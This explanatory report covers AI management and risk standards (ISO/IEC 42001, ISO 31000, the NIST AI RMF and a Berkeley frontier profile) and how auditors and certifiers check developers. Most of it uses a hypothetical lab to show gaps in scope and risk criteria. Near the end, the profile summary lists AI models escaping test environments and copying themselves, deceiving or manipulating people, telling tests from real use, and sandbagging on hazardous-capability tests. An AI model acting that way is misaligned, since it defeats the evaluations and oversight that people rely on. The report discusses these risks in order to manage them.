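# Management-system and risk-management standards for frontier AI developers, and who writes, maintains and audits them

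## What standards, audits and accreditation are

Management-system and risk-management standards are published documents on how an organisation should run its internal processes, including who decides, who checks, how staff judge risk and what they do when something goes wrong. Governments increasingly want outside checks on these processes at frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. Six companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed under a voluntary White House accord to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). The dates for agreeing control standards fall in the following January, so the companies are due to have auditors before they have settled what the auditors will check. Roberts and Ziosi had already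 noted in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025) that nobody had made clear what to standardise in advanced AI, when to do it, or who should do the work.

### Four kinds of standard

The World Trade Organization uses "standard" to mean a document from a recognised body that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for products and processes, and with which compliance is voluntary. The compulsory equivalent is a technical regulation, according to *Standards and Regulations* (2022), a summary by ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint information technology committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

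A terminology standard defines terms. ISO 9000 does this for quality management, and the Canadian standards body CSA Group describes it as the vocabulary for the whole ISO 9000 series. A buyer and a supplier in different countries who both work from it mean the same thing by "nonconformity". ISO/IEC JTC 1 regards a shared understanding of concepts as a precondition for any policy work on AI.

A product or performance standard specifies what a thing must be or do. One example is the size of a credit card, which CertBetter's *What Is the Full Form of ISO* cites along with the shipping container. An inspector can measure a card to determine whether it conforms. There is no comparable measurement for the safety of an AI model, and Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

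A management-system standard sets requirements for an organisation's processes, not its products. The best known is ISO 9001, which covers quality management. A bakery might earn an ISO 9001 certificate because it trains its staff, records complaints and corrects the causes of bad batches, but the certificate does not certify the quality of the bread itself. ISO/IEC 42001 is the management-system standard for organisations that build or use AI.

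A risk-management standard describes how to find risks and deal with them. A town council planning an outdoor concert could use ISO 31000, the general standard of this kind, to decide what to do about lightning and overcrowding. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000 to AI, and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (the NIST AI RMF) covers similar topics.

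Some of these documents contain requirements and others only guidance, and an organisation can be certified only against requirements. The American National Standards Institute's *It's crystal clear* (2010) explains that ISO 26000, on social responsibility, has no requirements to audit an organisation against, so no one can certify to it. The same reasoning applies to ISO 31000, which is subtitled "Guidelines". A developer can truthfully say that it follows ISO 31000, but a certifier would have no requirements to check it against.

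### Plan-do-check-act and the risk process

Management-system standards use a four-stage cycle of plan, do, check and act. Suppose a developer wants staff to test whether each model gives useful help with biological weapons before it is released to the public. In the planning stage, managers record this as an objective, name a person responsible and set aside computing time. Staff then run the tests. Checking means comparing the records with the rule. An internal auditor might discover that one release in five went out with the tests half finished because the launch date had moved. Acting means removing the cause, perhaps by giving the launch decision to someone who is not responsible for the launch date. The next round of planning starts from there. ISO's (2019) guidance on ISO 9001 applies the cycle to the whole system, each process within it and day-to-day operations.

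The cycle is a way to make sure a company does what it planned and learns from its lapses. It helps much less with choosing the plan, so a developer could follow all four stages faithfully and still have a weak objective.

A developer uses the risk process to decide which risks need attention. ISO 31000, published as ISO's *Risk management* (2018), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" and sets out the process in a fixed order. For the same developer, it would run roughly as follows.

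1. Set the scope and the criteria. Managers decide which model and which uses they are considering, and how much risk they will accept. They do this before they know the results.
2. Identify the risks. Staff list the sources of harm, the events that could follow and the consequences. One entry might be a novice who uses the model to grow a pathogen, another a thief who copies the model and strips out its safeguards.
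3. Analyse them. Staff estimate how likely each event is and how bad it would be. ISO accepts estimates in words as well as in numbers.
4. Evaluate them. Managers compare the estimates with the criteria from the first step and decide which risks need action.
5. Treat them. The developer adds controls, such as filters on the model's answers, or restricts access, or holds the model back. ISO defines a control as a measure that maintains or modifies risk, and warns in a note that controls may not always have the intended effect.
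6. Monitor and review. Staff watch whether the controls work and whether the risk has changed, and go back to earlier steps when it has.

Consultation with the people concerned, and record-keeping, run alongside all of this.

Risk managers use "evaluation" for the fourth step, the comparison with criteria, while AI researchers use it for a test of what a model can do or tends to do. The results of these tests are used in the third step. From here on, "evaluation" has the AI meaning unless the text is about the ISO process.

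The first step matters most for frontier AI, because ISO leaves the criteria to the organisation. ISO 31000 covers any organisation and any type of risk, so it could hardly contain a threshold for pathogens or stolen models. Two developers with identical models could follow the process exactly and, using different criteria, reach opposite decisions about release.

### The bodies that write the texts

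ISO is a worldwide federation of national standards bodies, and IEC is its counterpart for electrical and electronic technology. They share a committee for information technology, JTC 1, which has 22 subcommittees, 35 participating national bodies and more than 4,500 experts, according to *ISO/IEC JTC 1, Information technology* by ANSI, the US member of ISO. ISO set up the subcommittee for AI, SC 42, in 2017, and ANSI runs its secretariat. ISO's British member is BSI, the British Standards Institution.

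Only national members vote in SC 42. Outside organisations can join as liaisons, and ISO's list of liaisons includes the European Commission, the OECD, Consumers International and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies. Frontier developers are not on the list, but their employees take part through national delegations, as other experts do.

The main European counterparts are CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, which covers electrotechnical standards. They write European standards, some at the European Commission's request, and also adopt international ones. A standard's prefixes show which bodies wrote or adopted it. For example, BSI sells the international vocabulary for audits and certificates as *BS EN ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity assessment*. ISO and IEC wrote the text, the European bodies adopted it ("EN"), and Britain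 then adopted it ("BS").

NIST is not part of this structure. It is an agency of the US Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and voluntary guidance, and it has no general power to regulate companies. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works with developers to test models. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* mentions partnerships with CAISI for evaluations before release. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Those agreements cover models and do not make CAISI a certifier of companies.

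### From text to certificate

Four groups of people are involved in writing a standard and certifying a company to it. The first is the committee, whose members draft and negotiate the text. National bodies then vote on it, and ISO publishes it as an international standard only if at least 75% of those voting approve. The committee also revises the standard after publication. Brunato's *ISO 9001:2026 Published on September 16, 2026* describes the newest edition of ISO 9001 as an evolution of the 2015 text, with a transition period for companies certified to the old one.

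Next, a company adopts the standard. It decides which of its activities the system will cover, writes the policies the standard requires, assigns the roles and starts keeping records. Anyone who later reads the certificate should check which activities it covers, because a developer could certify the team that runs its chatbot and leave out the team that trains new models.

Then a certification body, a firm separate from ISO, audits the company. ISO does not certify anyone and does not let companies use its logo to advertise a certificate. ISO's *How to become a certification body* recommends that certifiers of management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, a standard for certifiers. A company that passes the initial audit must undergo further audits to keep its certificate, according to *ISO accreditation vs ISO certification* by DNV, a certifier. A certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate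 if the company stops meeting the requirements.

Last, an accreditation body checks the certifier. Most countries have a national one, such as ANAB in the United States. These bodies recognise one another's work through international arrangements, so a certificate issued in one country can be accepted in another. As ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation* explains, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated has managed these arrangements since 1 January 2026. It replaced two organisations, one for certifiers and one for laboratories.

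ISO advises customers to look for an accredited certifier, but says that accreditation is not compulsory and that a certifier without it may still be reputable. Auditors have pointed out the same gap in the White House accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors, and an auditor from the firm A-LIGN called for rules for the profession in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). Both have a commercial interest, since Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and strict entry rules would keep out cheaper rivals. But the gap is real, because without accreditation or something like it, a customer has only the auditor's own word that the auditor is competent.

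Certification and accreditation both depend on what the committee wrote into the standard. The accreditation body checks whether the certifier works properly, and the certifier checks whether the company meets the standard's requirements. If the committee left a danger out of those requirements, neither body has a clear basis for raising it.

### Five statements about one company

News reports and policy proposals often use "audit", "evaluation" and "certification" interchangeably. The White House accord calls for an external "auditor or evaluator", as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). An auditor and an evaluator could produce very different reports. The table applies the terms to an imaginary developer. The definitions it uses, except that of evaluation, come from ISO/IEC's vocabulary, *Conformity assessment* (2020).

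| Activity | Who does it | What they might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The developer's testers, a government institute or an outside laboratory | The model correctly answered 38 of 100 questions about growing a dangerous virus. |
| Audit | An examiner with criteria fixed in advance | The developer's policy requires that test before every release; the records show it for four releases out of five. |
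| Attestation, here by the developer itself | A company officer | We meet the requirements of the standard. |
| Certification | An independent certification body | The management system for these named activities meets the standard. |
| Accreditation | An accreditation body | This certification body is competent and impartial. (The statement is not about the developer at all.) |

Attestation, the broadest of these terms, covers any formal statement that requirements have been shown to be met, including certification and accreditation. A company's attestation of its own conformity is properly called a "declaration".

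An audit determines whether a developer met stated criteria, so its finding can be favorable when a model's evaluation results are bad, or the reverse. A developer may have excellent records of a model that performs alarmingly in tests, or no adequate records of a harmless one. An auditor can use evaluation results as evidence and may also examine how the testers got them. An investigation without stated criteria may be very useful, but it is not an audit in the ISO/IEC sense.

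ISO and IEC call an assessment first-party when the company being assessed does it, second-party when a customer or someone else with a user's interest does it, and third-party when the assessor is independent of the company and has no such interest. An assessment by an outside consultant who works under the company's control is still first-party, so whether an outside firm's audit is independent depends partly on the terms of its contract.

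British officials use a looser term, "AI assurance", for all the ways of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) put the number of companies in the UK AI assurance market at more than 524 and the market's value in 2024 at about £1.01 billion. Third-party specialists were a fairly small part of that market.

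### When a voluntary standard binds

A company that ignores a voluntary standard breaks no law. The pressure to comply most often comes from contracts. A customer can make certification a condition of doing business, which is why DNV calls the certificate a possible "ticket for trade". If a signed contract includes that condition, a supplier that lets its certificate lapse may be in breach. Governments can do the same on a larger scale by writing a standard into their tenders for AI services, and so reach companies they have never regulated.

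Liability is a less certain route. In a negligence case, a court asks what a reasonably careful company would have done, and a claimant can offer a widely used standard as evidence of that. A defendant can likewise point to its certificate, but ISO/IEC notes that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide a contractual or other legal guarantee.

Legislators can also refer to a standard directly, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 distinguishes three levels of legal effect. A law may mention the standard without attaching any legal consequence to following it. It may have the authorities presume that a company that meets the standard complies with the law, while leaving other companies free to prove compliance another way, as with the European Union's harmonised standards. Or it may make the standard compulsory. The committee adds that comparatively few standards support regulation.

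Legislators can require audits without requiring companies to follow a standard, and vice versa. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the campaign group Transparency Coalition, credits three US states with laying the groundwork for audits of frontier models. The White House accord does not legally require either audits or adherence to a standard. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a company that misses the December deadline faces no penalty.

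## Certifying developers to ISO/IEC 42001

Governments and customers that want outside checks on frontier developers could use ISO/IEC 42001. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023, and several frontier developers are already certified to it. Many of its public supporters work for certified companies, so they have a commercial interest. But its supporters have good arguments, and anyone who proposes something new has to explain what this standard lacks.

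### The case for the existing standard

ISO/IEC 42001 has a wider reach than any AI law. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), and SIST's *Information technology* (2026) is the Slovenian edition of a European adoption. A developer with customers in both countries can show them the same certificate, which CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, calls AI's "first global trust mark". Governments, however, regulate AI differently. CEPA notes that the European Union has postponed some of its strictest duties for high-risk AI to 2027 and 2028, while Britain relies on its existing regulators and the United States on older laws, state rules and voluntary guidance.

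Certifiers can already audit against ISO/IEC 42001, while the NIST AI RMF has no comparable official certificate. IBM, which is certified to the standard, describes it as the first globally recognised framework for external audits of how companies build, deploy and maintain AI. A government that preferred a new standard would have to wait for a committee to draft it and for certifiers to learn it.

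Developers can add ISO/IEC 42001 to audits they already undergo. ISO's management-system standards share clause numbers, clause titles and core text, so a company certified to ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security, already has procedures for controlling documents and correcting lapses. An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 describes using the two standards together as "of great benefit". Certifiers do combine such audits. BSI's *Assessment Report* on Microsoft 365 records one annual audit that covered information security, privacy and business continuity.

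For severe risks, the most important argument for certification is that it makes top management responsible. ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to set an AI policy, provide resources, assign roles and review the results. A chief executive who has approved the policy and attended the reviews will find it hard to claim ignorance later. In a company without such a system, safety may depend on a few conscientious employees and on who happens to attend the launch meeting. Oracle, another certificate holder, contrasts a repeatable management system with "a series of ad hoc checklists".

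### What the clauses require

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10 and follow the plan-do-check-act cycle. Clauses 4 to 7 mainly concern planning, clause 8 doing, clause 9 checking and clause 10 acting.

Under clause 4, the company examines its situation and identifies its role. It could be a producer that develops and tests models, a provider that sells services, a customer, or several of these. It lists the interested parties, such as users and regulators, and decides which of their requirements the management system will address. Then it sets the system's boundaries in a written scope, which determines what every later clause applies to.

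Clause 5 requires top management to set an AI policy that suits the company's purpose, gives a framework for setting objectives, and commits the company to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement. Top management must also make someone responsible for ensuring that the management system conforms to the standard and for reporting on how well it works.

Clause 6, which covers risk, matters most for a frontier developer. It follows the same order as ISO 31000, starting with risk criteria that the company sets for itself. Staff then look for risks to the company's AI objectives and consider the possible consequences for the company, individuals and societies. The assessment method must give consistent and comparable results when staff repeat it.

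The company must also have a process for an AI system impact assessment. Staff determine how a system's deployment, intended use and "foreseeable misuse" could affect individuals, groups and societies, and they consider the findings in the risk assessment. A bank's managers might rate a faulty loan model as a small risk to the bank, but the impact assessment would show the harm to the applicants it wrongly turned down.

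The next step is risk treatment, in which the company chooses what to do about each risk and which controls it needs. It then compares those controls with Annex A, a list of 38 reference controls. These include an AI policy, a channel for staff to report concerns, records of where data came from, criteria for testing, a deployment plan and the division of responsibilities with suppliers. The company does not have to use them all, and it may have to add its own.

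The company records the outcome in a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has adopted or excluded, with reasons. A hospital that only buys AI tools could exclude the controls on system design. A company can justify an exclusion by showing that its risk assessment found the control unnecessary and that no external rule requires it. The statement's quality therefore depends on the risk assessment. If staff never identified a danger, the company has no reason to list a control for it, and a reader would notice the gap only if they already knew what was missing. Designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after treatment.

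Annex B gives guidance on each control, using "should" rather than "shall". The Bureau of Indian Standards' version suggests that developers set release criteria, such as tests that a system must pass and approvals that staff must obtain. If a system cannot meet the company's criteria, the company should reconsider or manage the shortcomings, which it may do by changing the intended use or the performance requirements. The guidance does not oblige the company to withhold the system, and the company does not have to explain in its statement of applicability why it ignored a piece of guidance.

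Clause 7 covers staff, training, communication and documents. Under clause 8, the company carries out its plans and repeats the risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when someone proposes a significant change.

Clause 9 requires internal audits and management reviews. In an internal audit, someone impartial examines whether the system meets the standard and the company's own rules, and reports to the relevant managers. In a management review, top management looks at audit results, trends in lapses and external changes, and decides what to improve. Clause 10 requires the company to correct each lapse, consider its causes and check for similar lapses elsewhere.

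Two other documents help with the hardest parts of clause 6. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on AI risk management, and ISO/IEC 42001 refers to it for advice on how much risk to accept, more detail on sources of risk, and ways to fit impact analysis into the wider process. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, explains when in a system's life to carry out an impact assessment, who should take part and what to document, including reasonably foreseeable misuse. Like ISO 31000, both offer only guidance, so organizations cannot be certified to them, and neither sets a level of acceptable risk.

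### From first audit to renewal

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers, the first audit has two stages. In stage one, the auditors read the documents, discuss the scope and judge whether the company is ready. They expect it to have planned and begun its own internal audits and management reviews. In stage two, they use interviews, observation and records to check whether staff work as the documents describe. The company must correct any major nonconformity before it can receive a certificate, but the certifier can accept a plan for correcting a minor one. The people who carried out the audit must not decide whether to grant the certificate.

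A certificate lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers part of the system, and carries out a fuller audit before renewal. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024 and completed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings, according to Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*. Companies can keep management-system certificates beyond the first three years by renewing them. Google's certificate for quality management, in the copy issued by EY CertifyPoint (2025), dates from June 2021.

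Auditors work from samples throughout. They may pull the records for two model releases out of ten, and if both are in order, they will probably never see a third release for which nobody ran the tests. A frontier developer can also train and release several models between surveillance audits. The company has to repeat its risk assessments when it makes a significant change, but the auditors may not look at the results for months.

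The UK Accreditation Service accredited BSI as its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier in January 2026, according to CEPA. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for such certifiers since 2025.

### An invented example: a model that may help with biological weapons

The last model from Larkfield, a hypothetical lab, helped novices slightly with growing a virus. In a harmless laboratory exercise, 10 in 100 novices succeeded without the model and 14 in 100 succeeded with it. Larkfield is about to train a much larger model, and its researchers forecast that 35 in 100 novices will succeed with it, 25 percentage points more than without a model.

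Clause 6.1.4, on impact assessment, covers the problem because it includes foreseeable misuse. Nobody at Larkfield intends the model to be used for growing viruses, but that use is foreseeable after the last results. Clause 8.2 then requires a new risk assessment because the training run is a significant change. If Larkfield does both assessments conscientiously, an auditor could follow the issue through the whole management system.

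| Clause | What Larkfield does | Record the auditor asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | Includes training, internal use and release in the system | The written scope |
| 6.1.1 | Decides to accept an increase of at most 10 points in novices' success | The risk criteria |
| 6.1.4, 8.4 | Names virus growing as a foreseeable misuse and describes who could be harmed | The impact assessment for the new model |
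| 6.1.2, 8.2 | Forecasts 25 points, estimates the consequences and compares them with the limit | The results of the risk assessment |
| 6.1.3, 8.3 | Filters the training data, guards the model's files, and plans tests during training and before release | The treatment plan, the statement of applicability, and a manager's acceptance of the residual risk |
| 9.2, 9.3 | Checks internally that the tests took place; top management reviews the findings | The internal audit report and the results of the review |
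| 10.2 | Finds out why a team skipped one test and changes the procedure | The record of the lapse and its correction |

Larkfield would have to design some of these measures itself, because none of the 38 reference controls mentions dangerous knowledge in a model. Annex B lists model stealing among the security threats and discusses misuse to spread misinformation or deny people loans. The sources of risk in Annex C include poor data, faulty hardware and immature technology, but not malicious users. The standard is broad enough to let Larkfield deal with biological weapons properly, but Larkfield's staff would have to raise the subject themselves.

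Larkfield's managers could instead set the limit in the table at an increase of 50 points, because they think rival labs will soon release something similar. The forecast of 25 points would then fall well within the limit. Larkfield would drop the data filter as unnecessary and record its reasons, and a manager would sign. The auditor can check that criteria exist, that staff applied them and that the right person accepted the risk. Larkfield would pass all three checks and keep its certificate, because no clause sets a stricter limit than Larkfield's own.

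ISO/IEC 42001 provides a partial safeguard, but it relies on limits set outside the standard. The AI policy must commit the company to meeting applicable requirements, and the company must take those requirements into account when it sets its objectives. If a law or customer contract capped the increase at 10 points, Larkfield's choice of 50 would conflict with its own policy, and the auditor could report a nonconformity. Larkfield's published safety framework might have a similar effect if the company had made it part of the management system.

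An easier way round is for Larkfield to define the scope as "provision of the Larkfield assistant to business customers". Clause 4.3 requires the company to consider the issues it faces and the needs of interested parties when it sets the scope. A good auditor might question one this narrow, but the clause does not list any activity that a developer must include. This scope would leave the training run, and the researchers' own use of the model in the months before release, outside the certified system. Product staff would assess biological misuse only when the model reached them, much as they would assess a supplier's component. By then, the company would long since have decided to train the model, and someone could have stolen the model's files or a researcher could have misused it.

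A narrow scope also weakens the argument about responsibility. Under the standard's definitions, if the management system covers only part of a company, "top management" means the people who direct that part. The head of Larkfield's business products could therefore carry out every duty in clause 5, while the chief executive who approved the training run would have no duties under that clause.

Even if the scope includes training, the company partly controls when it assesses impacts, since Annex B suggests that developers choose the stages themselves. An auditor could use the rule about significant changes to insist on an assessment before a large training run, but Larkfield might reply that the change comes when it deploys the model. The standard would be much stronger for frontier developers if it specified whether a large training run counts as a significant change.

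### Which developers hold certificates

CEPA lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The four below are the most relevant to frontier AI. The main descriptions of their certificates are in Anthropic (2025), OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* and Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview*.

| Company | Coverage, as the company describes it | Certifier |
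|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Our AI management system", with no list of activities in the announcement | Schellman, accredited by ANAB |
| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models, with OpenAI as producer and provider | Not named on the page |
| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | Not named on the page |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat; separately, Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot | Mastermind, accredited by the International Accreditation Service |

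OpenAI's description is the broadest. It includes models as well as services, and the producer role in ISO/IEC 42001 extends to developers, testers and evaluators. But it does not make clear whether the management system covers a model that OpenAI uses internally and never sells. Customers also cannot easily check coverage product by product. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, shows which enterprise products are covered by its security and privacy audits but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001.

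Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on 13 January 2025 and described itself as one of the first frontier labs to have one. The announcement refers to policies for designing, developing and deploying AI systems, which suggests that the certified management system covers model development, but only the certificate and its scope statement could confirm that. Anthropic publishes the certificate on its Trust Center. In a public register of security credentials, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) shows an ISO/IEC 42001 entry created or renewed in October 2025. Anthropic's support site lists the certificate in an article about commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API, and refers consumer users to another page. On the usual three-year cycle, the certificate should come up for renewal around the start of 2028.

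Google and Microsoft describe the coverage of their certifications by product. Google Cloud's first announcement, *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (Manfra, 2024), concerned its cloud business. Google now includes the Gemini app as well, but its description does not mention the Google DeepMind teams that train the Gemini models.

Microsoft's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word and Excel, covers a product that relies on other companies' models. Microsoft obtained the certificate in March 2025, when Copilot ran on OpenAI's models. By 2026 Copilot also used Anthropic's Claude, and Microsoft had extended the certificate to Copilot Studio, according to Neowin's *Microsoft 365 Copilot clears AI security audit once again*. An auditor of Copilot can examine how Microsoft chooses and supervises its suppliers, but has little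 opportunity to examine how Anthropic trained Claude. Microsoft similarly tells its own customers that they can use its certificate as evidence, but must hire an assessor to examine their own controls and how they have set up Copilot.

Companies can define the scope of their certification around models. IBM's certificate applies to the management system for Granite, its family of language models. Oracle has several certified management systems, including one for AI services in its cloud and another for health services. For the health services system, it states whether it acts as producer or provider. Readers learn more from either approach than from a statement that a company "is certified".

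Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers are not on CEPA's list of six certificate holders, though the list may be incomplete and Chinese certificates get little coverage in English. Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026) includes a self-assessment questionnaire on security controls for xAI's model, Grok. A self-assessment of security is much weaker evidence of AI management than an accredited certificate.

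### Does the certificate show that a model is safe?

Critics object that the certificate shows that a process exists, but people may read it as proof that the model is safe. CEPA considers the certificate useful but accepts that it does not guarantee that ChatGPT will answer accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude. Certifiers also limit what they claim. In the current copy of Google's quality-management certificate, EY CertifyPoint (2026) disclaims "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization" because the assessment relied on samples. It also does not permit Google to label products or services with the certificate. That certificate is for ISO 9001, but the same limits apply to any management-system audit that relies on samples.

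The companies are less careful in their own announcements. Manfra wrote that the certificate gives customers further assurance that Google's AI services meet industry standards for "quality, safety, and ethical considerations", but the audit covered Google's processes, not the safety of the services. Google Cloud acknowledges elsewhere that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

A clean audit is also hard for the public to interpret. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reported that the 2026 audit of Microsoft 365 Copilot recorded no nonconformities and no suggestions for improvement. AWS's surveillance audit had no findings either. Both companies may run excellent systems, but a lenient auditor or undemanding internal rules would produce the same result. Customers with access to the full audit reports can judge this better than the public can.

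Supporters reply that tests of the product are not enough on their own. Oracle argues that developers need a management system because they cannot always guarantee an AI system's outputs in advance. An outside laboratory could show beyond doubt that Larkfield's new model helps novices grow viruses, but the result would change nothing if it sat in a researcher's inbox until after the launch. Someone has to receive the result, compare it with a limit and have the authority to stop the release. Staff also have to repeat the test when the model changes. These are management tasks that a certifier can check.

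The reply is right that developers need such a process, but it does not show that ISO/IEC 42001 makes the process strict enough. Larkfield's certificate would look the same whether its limit was 10 points or 50. Critics therefore have good grounds to reject the certificate as evidence of safety, though their case against the standard as a starting point is much weaker. Whether certified companies behave better is a separate question, which researchers have studied in older industries.

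The European Union commissioned a separate quality-management standard for high-risk AI because its law imposes specific duties that general AI management does not cover. Developers could also build on ISO/IEC 42001 without rewriting it. Annex D describes how companies can combine it with standards for particular sectors, such as food safety and medical devices. A maker of AI diagnostic software, for example, can run its AI management system alongside ISO 13485, the quality standard for medical devices. A companion document for frontier developers would have to bring training and internal use into scope, require an assessment before each large training run, and have someone other than the company set at least some of the limits on risk.

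## Writing frontier profiles of the NIST and ISO standards

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have written a companion document of roughly this kind, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), although they based it on the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 23894 instead of ISO/IEC 42001. A profile adapts a general framework to one technology by selecting, ranking and detailing its steps. The researchers find that all areas of NIST's guidance apply at least partly to the most capable models, but that some are more pressing than others. On this view, the general frameworks are sound and frontier AI does not need a separate standard, but someone has to work out what NIST's very general guidance means for a company like Larkfield, the hypothetical lab whose next model may help novices grow viruses.

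### The four functions of the NIST AI RMF

NIST released the framework for voluntary use on 26 January 2023, after several drafts and workshops, according to the agency's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework divides AI risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

A hospital that wants software to read chest X-rays could use the four functions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as follows. Under Govern, it names a doctor who is responsible for the software and trains the staff who will use it. Under Map, staff work out which patients the software will affect and what could cause it to miss a tumour. Under Measure, they compare its readings with those of radiologists and check whether it does worse for some groups of patients. Under Manage, they decide whether to use it, under what conditions, and who can switch it off.

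The functions contain 19 categories, which are divided into subcategories. *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (Saxton, 2026) counts 72 subcategories. Each describes a result that the organisation should achieve. For example, Map 1.5, the fifth subcategory in the first category of Map, concerns how much risk the organisation will tolerate. NIST's companion Playbook suggests actions and questions for each subcategory.

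The framework has to suit hospitals, banks and software firms, so its 72 subcategories are short and abstract, and Larkfield uses the same ones as the hospital.

The writer of a profile goes through NIST's list of subcategories with one kind of user in mind. The Berkeley team added several pages of instructions and references for some subcategories but nothing for Map 1.4, on the business value of an AI system, because NIST's general guidance was enough.

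### The Berkeley profile

The team released version 1.0 in 2023 and version 1.1 in January 2025. Its members include Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. In its own account of the first version, *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2023), the team reports that more than 100 people from industry, government, universities and civil society gave feedback or otherwise took part.

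The profile is mainly for the few companies that develop large, state-of-the-art models. It also applies to research projects and to models that a company plans to use only internally because, as Barrett and colleagues point out, anyone with access to such a model could misuse it. To follow the profile faithfully, Larkfield would therefore have to apply it to more than the assistant it sells to businesses, whereas it could limit an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to that product.

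Nine steps have high priority, and the team regards them as the minimum for anyone who uses the profile.

| What the developer should do | Place in the NIST AI RMF |
|---|---|
| Go through the other eight steps again before deciding on a major stage or investment | Manage 1.1 |
| Take on the risk work that it is better informed or better equipped to do than its customers and suppliers | Govern 2.1 |
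| Set limits that rule out unacceptable risks | Map 1.5 |
| Identify foreseeable uses, misuses and effects | Map 1.1 |
| Identify whether the model could lead to severe or catastrophic harm | Map 5.1 |
| Have testers attack the model to find dangerous abilities and weaknesses | Measure 1.1 |
| Keep track of important risks that nobody can yet measure | Measure 1.1, Measure 3.2 |
| Reduce risk throughout the model's life, for example through independent audits and gradual increases in scale | Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4 |
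| Report the risks inside and outside the company | Govern 4.2 |

The step under Govern 2.1 helps with products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, which rely on other companies' models. Under the profile, Anthropic, which develops one of those models, would be responsible for whatever only the model's developer can test or change, such as dangerous abilities that emerge during training, and Microsoft would test its own application.

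NIST's Map 5.1 covers the likelihood and size of each effect an organisation has identified. Barrett and colleagues add a list of things to look for, including help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, and an ability to deceive or manipulate people. The list also includes failures that affect many users at once because thousands of applications rely on the same model, and loss of control, such as a system escaping its test environment and copying itself to another computer. Version 1.1 has more on models that can tell a test from real use and on "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its actual ability when tested for hazardous abilities.

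The list is useful because the company can't deal with a danger until someone there has thought of it. Under ISO/IEC 42001 alone, Larkfield's staff would have to raise biological weapons themselves. The profile lists the subject, so staff using it would have to explain leaving it out.

The team published a separate document that matches its guidance to clauses of ISO/IEC 23894, the European Union's AI Act and several sets of voluntary commitments. A developer that already uses ISO/IEC 23894 can therefore add the profile without switching to NIST's framework. The NIST framework and the ISO standard are fairly easy to match. Map 1.5 corresponds to the criteria that a company sets at the start of the ISO process, and Manage 1.3 to risk treatment. But someone has to keep such comparisons up to date. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* includes a January 2023 comparison, which NIST now marks as superseded,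 between the AI RMF and the final draft of ISO/IEC 23894.

### From one general sentence to an instruction

A profile can add a lot to NIST's Map 1.5, which reads in full, "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." Larkfield could satisfy this by limiting the increase in novices' success rate to 10 percentage points, or to 50, or by writing a memo saying its managers have a moderate appetite for risk.

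NIST's Playbook is more specific. It suggests that an organisation identify the maximum risk above which it will not deploy a system, or will withdraw one early. The memo would no longer be enough, because Larkfield would need a threshold that determines whether the model is released, though it could still set that threshold at 50.

Barrett and colleagues go further, recommending that a developer's limits rule out any substantial probability of severe or catastrophic outcomes that the developer has not adequately mitigated. They want the limits to reflect widely recognised ideas of unacceptable risk to users, society and the planet as well as the company's own tolerance, and they suggest a margin of safety between the worst plausible failure and the limit. In their example, a developer should not build or deploy an AI agent capable of causing physical or psychological harm, for instance through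 advanced manipulation, if there is a substantial chance that it will not follow human intentions and nobody can adequately prevent or detect this.

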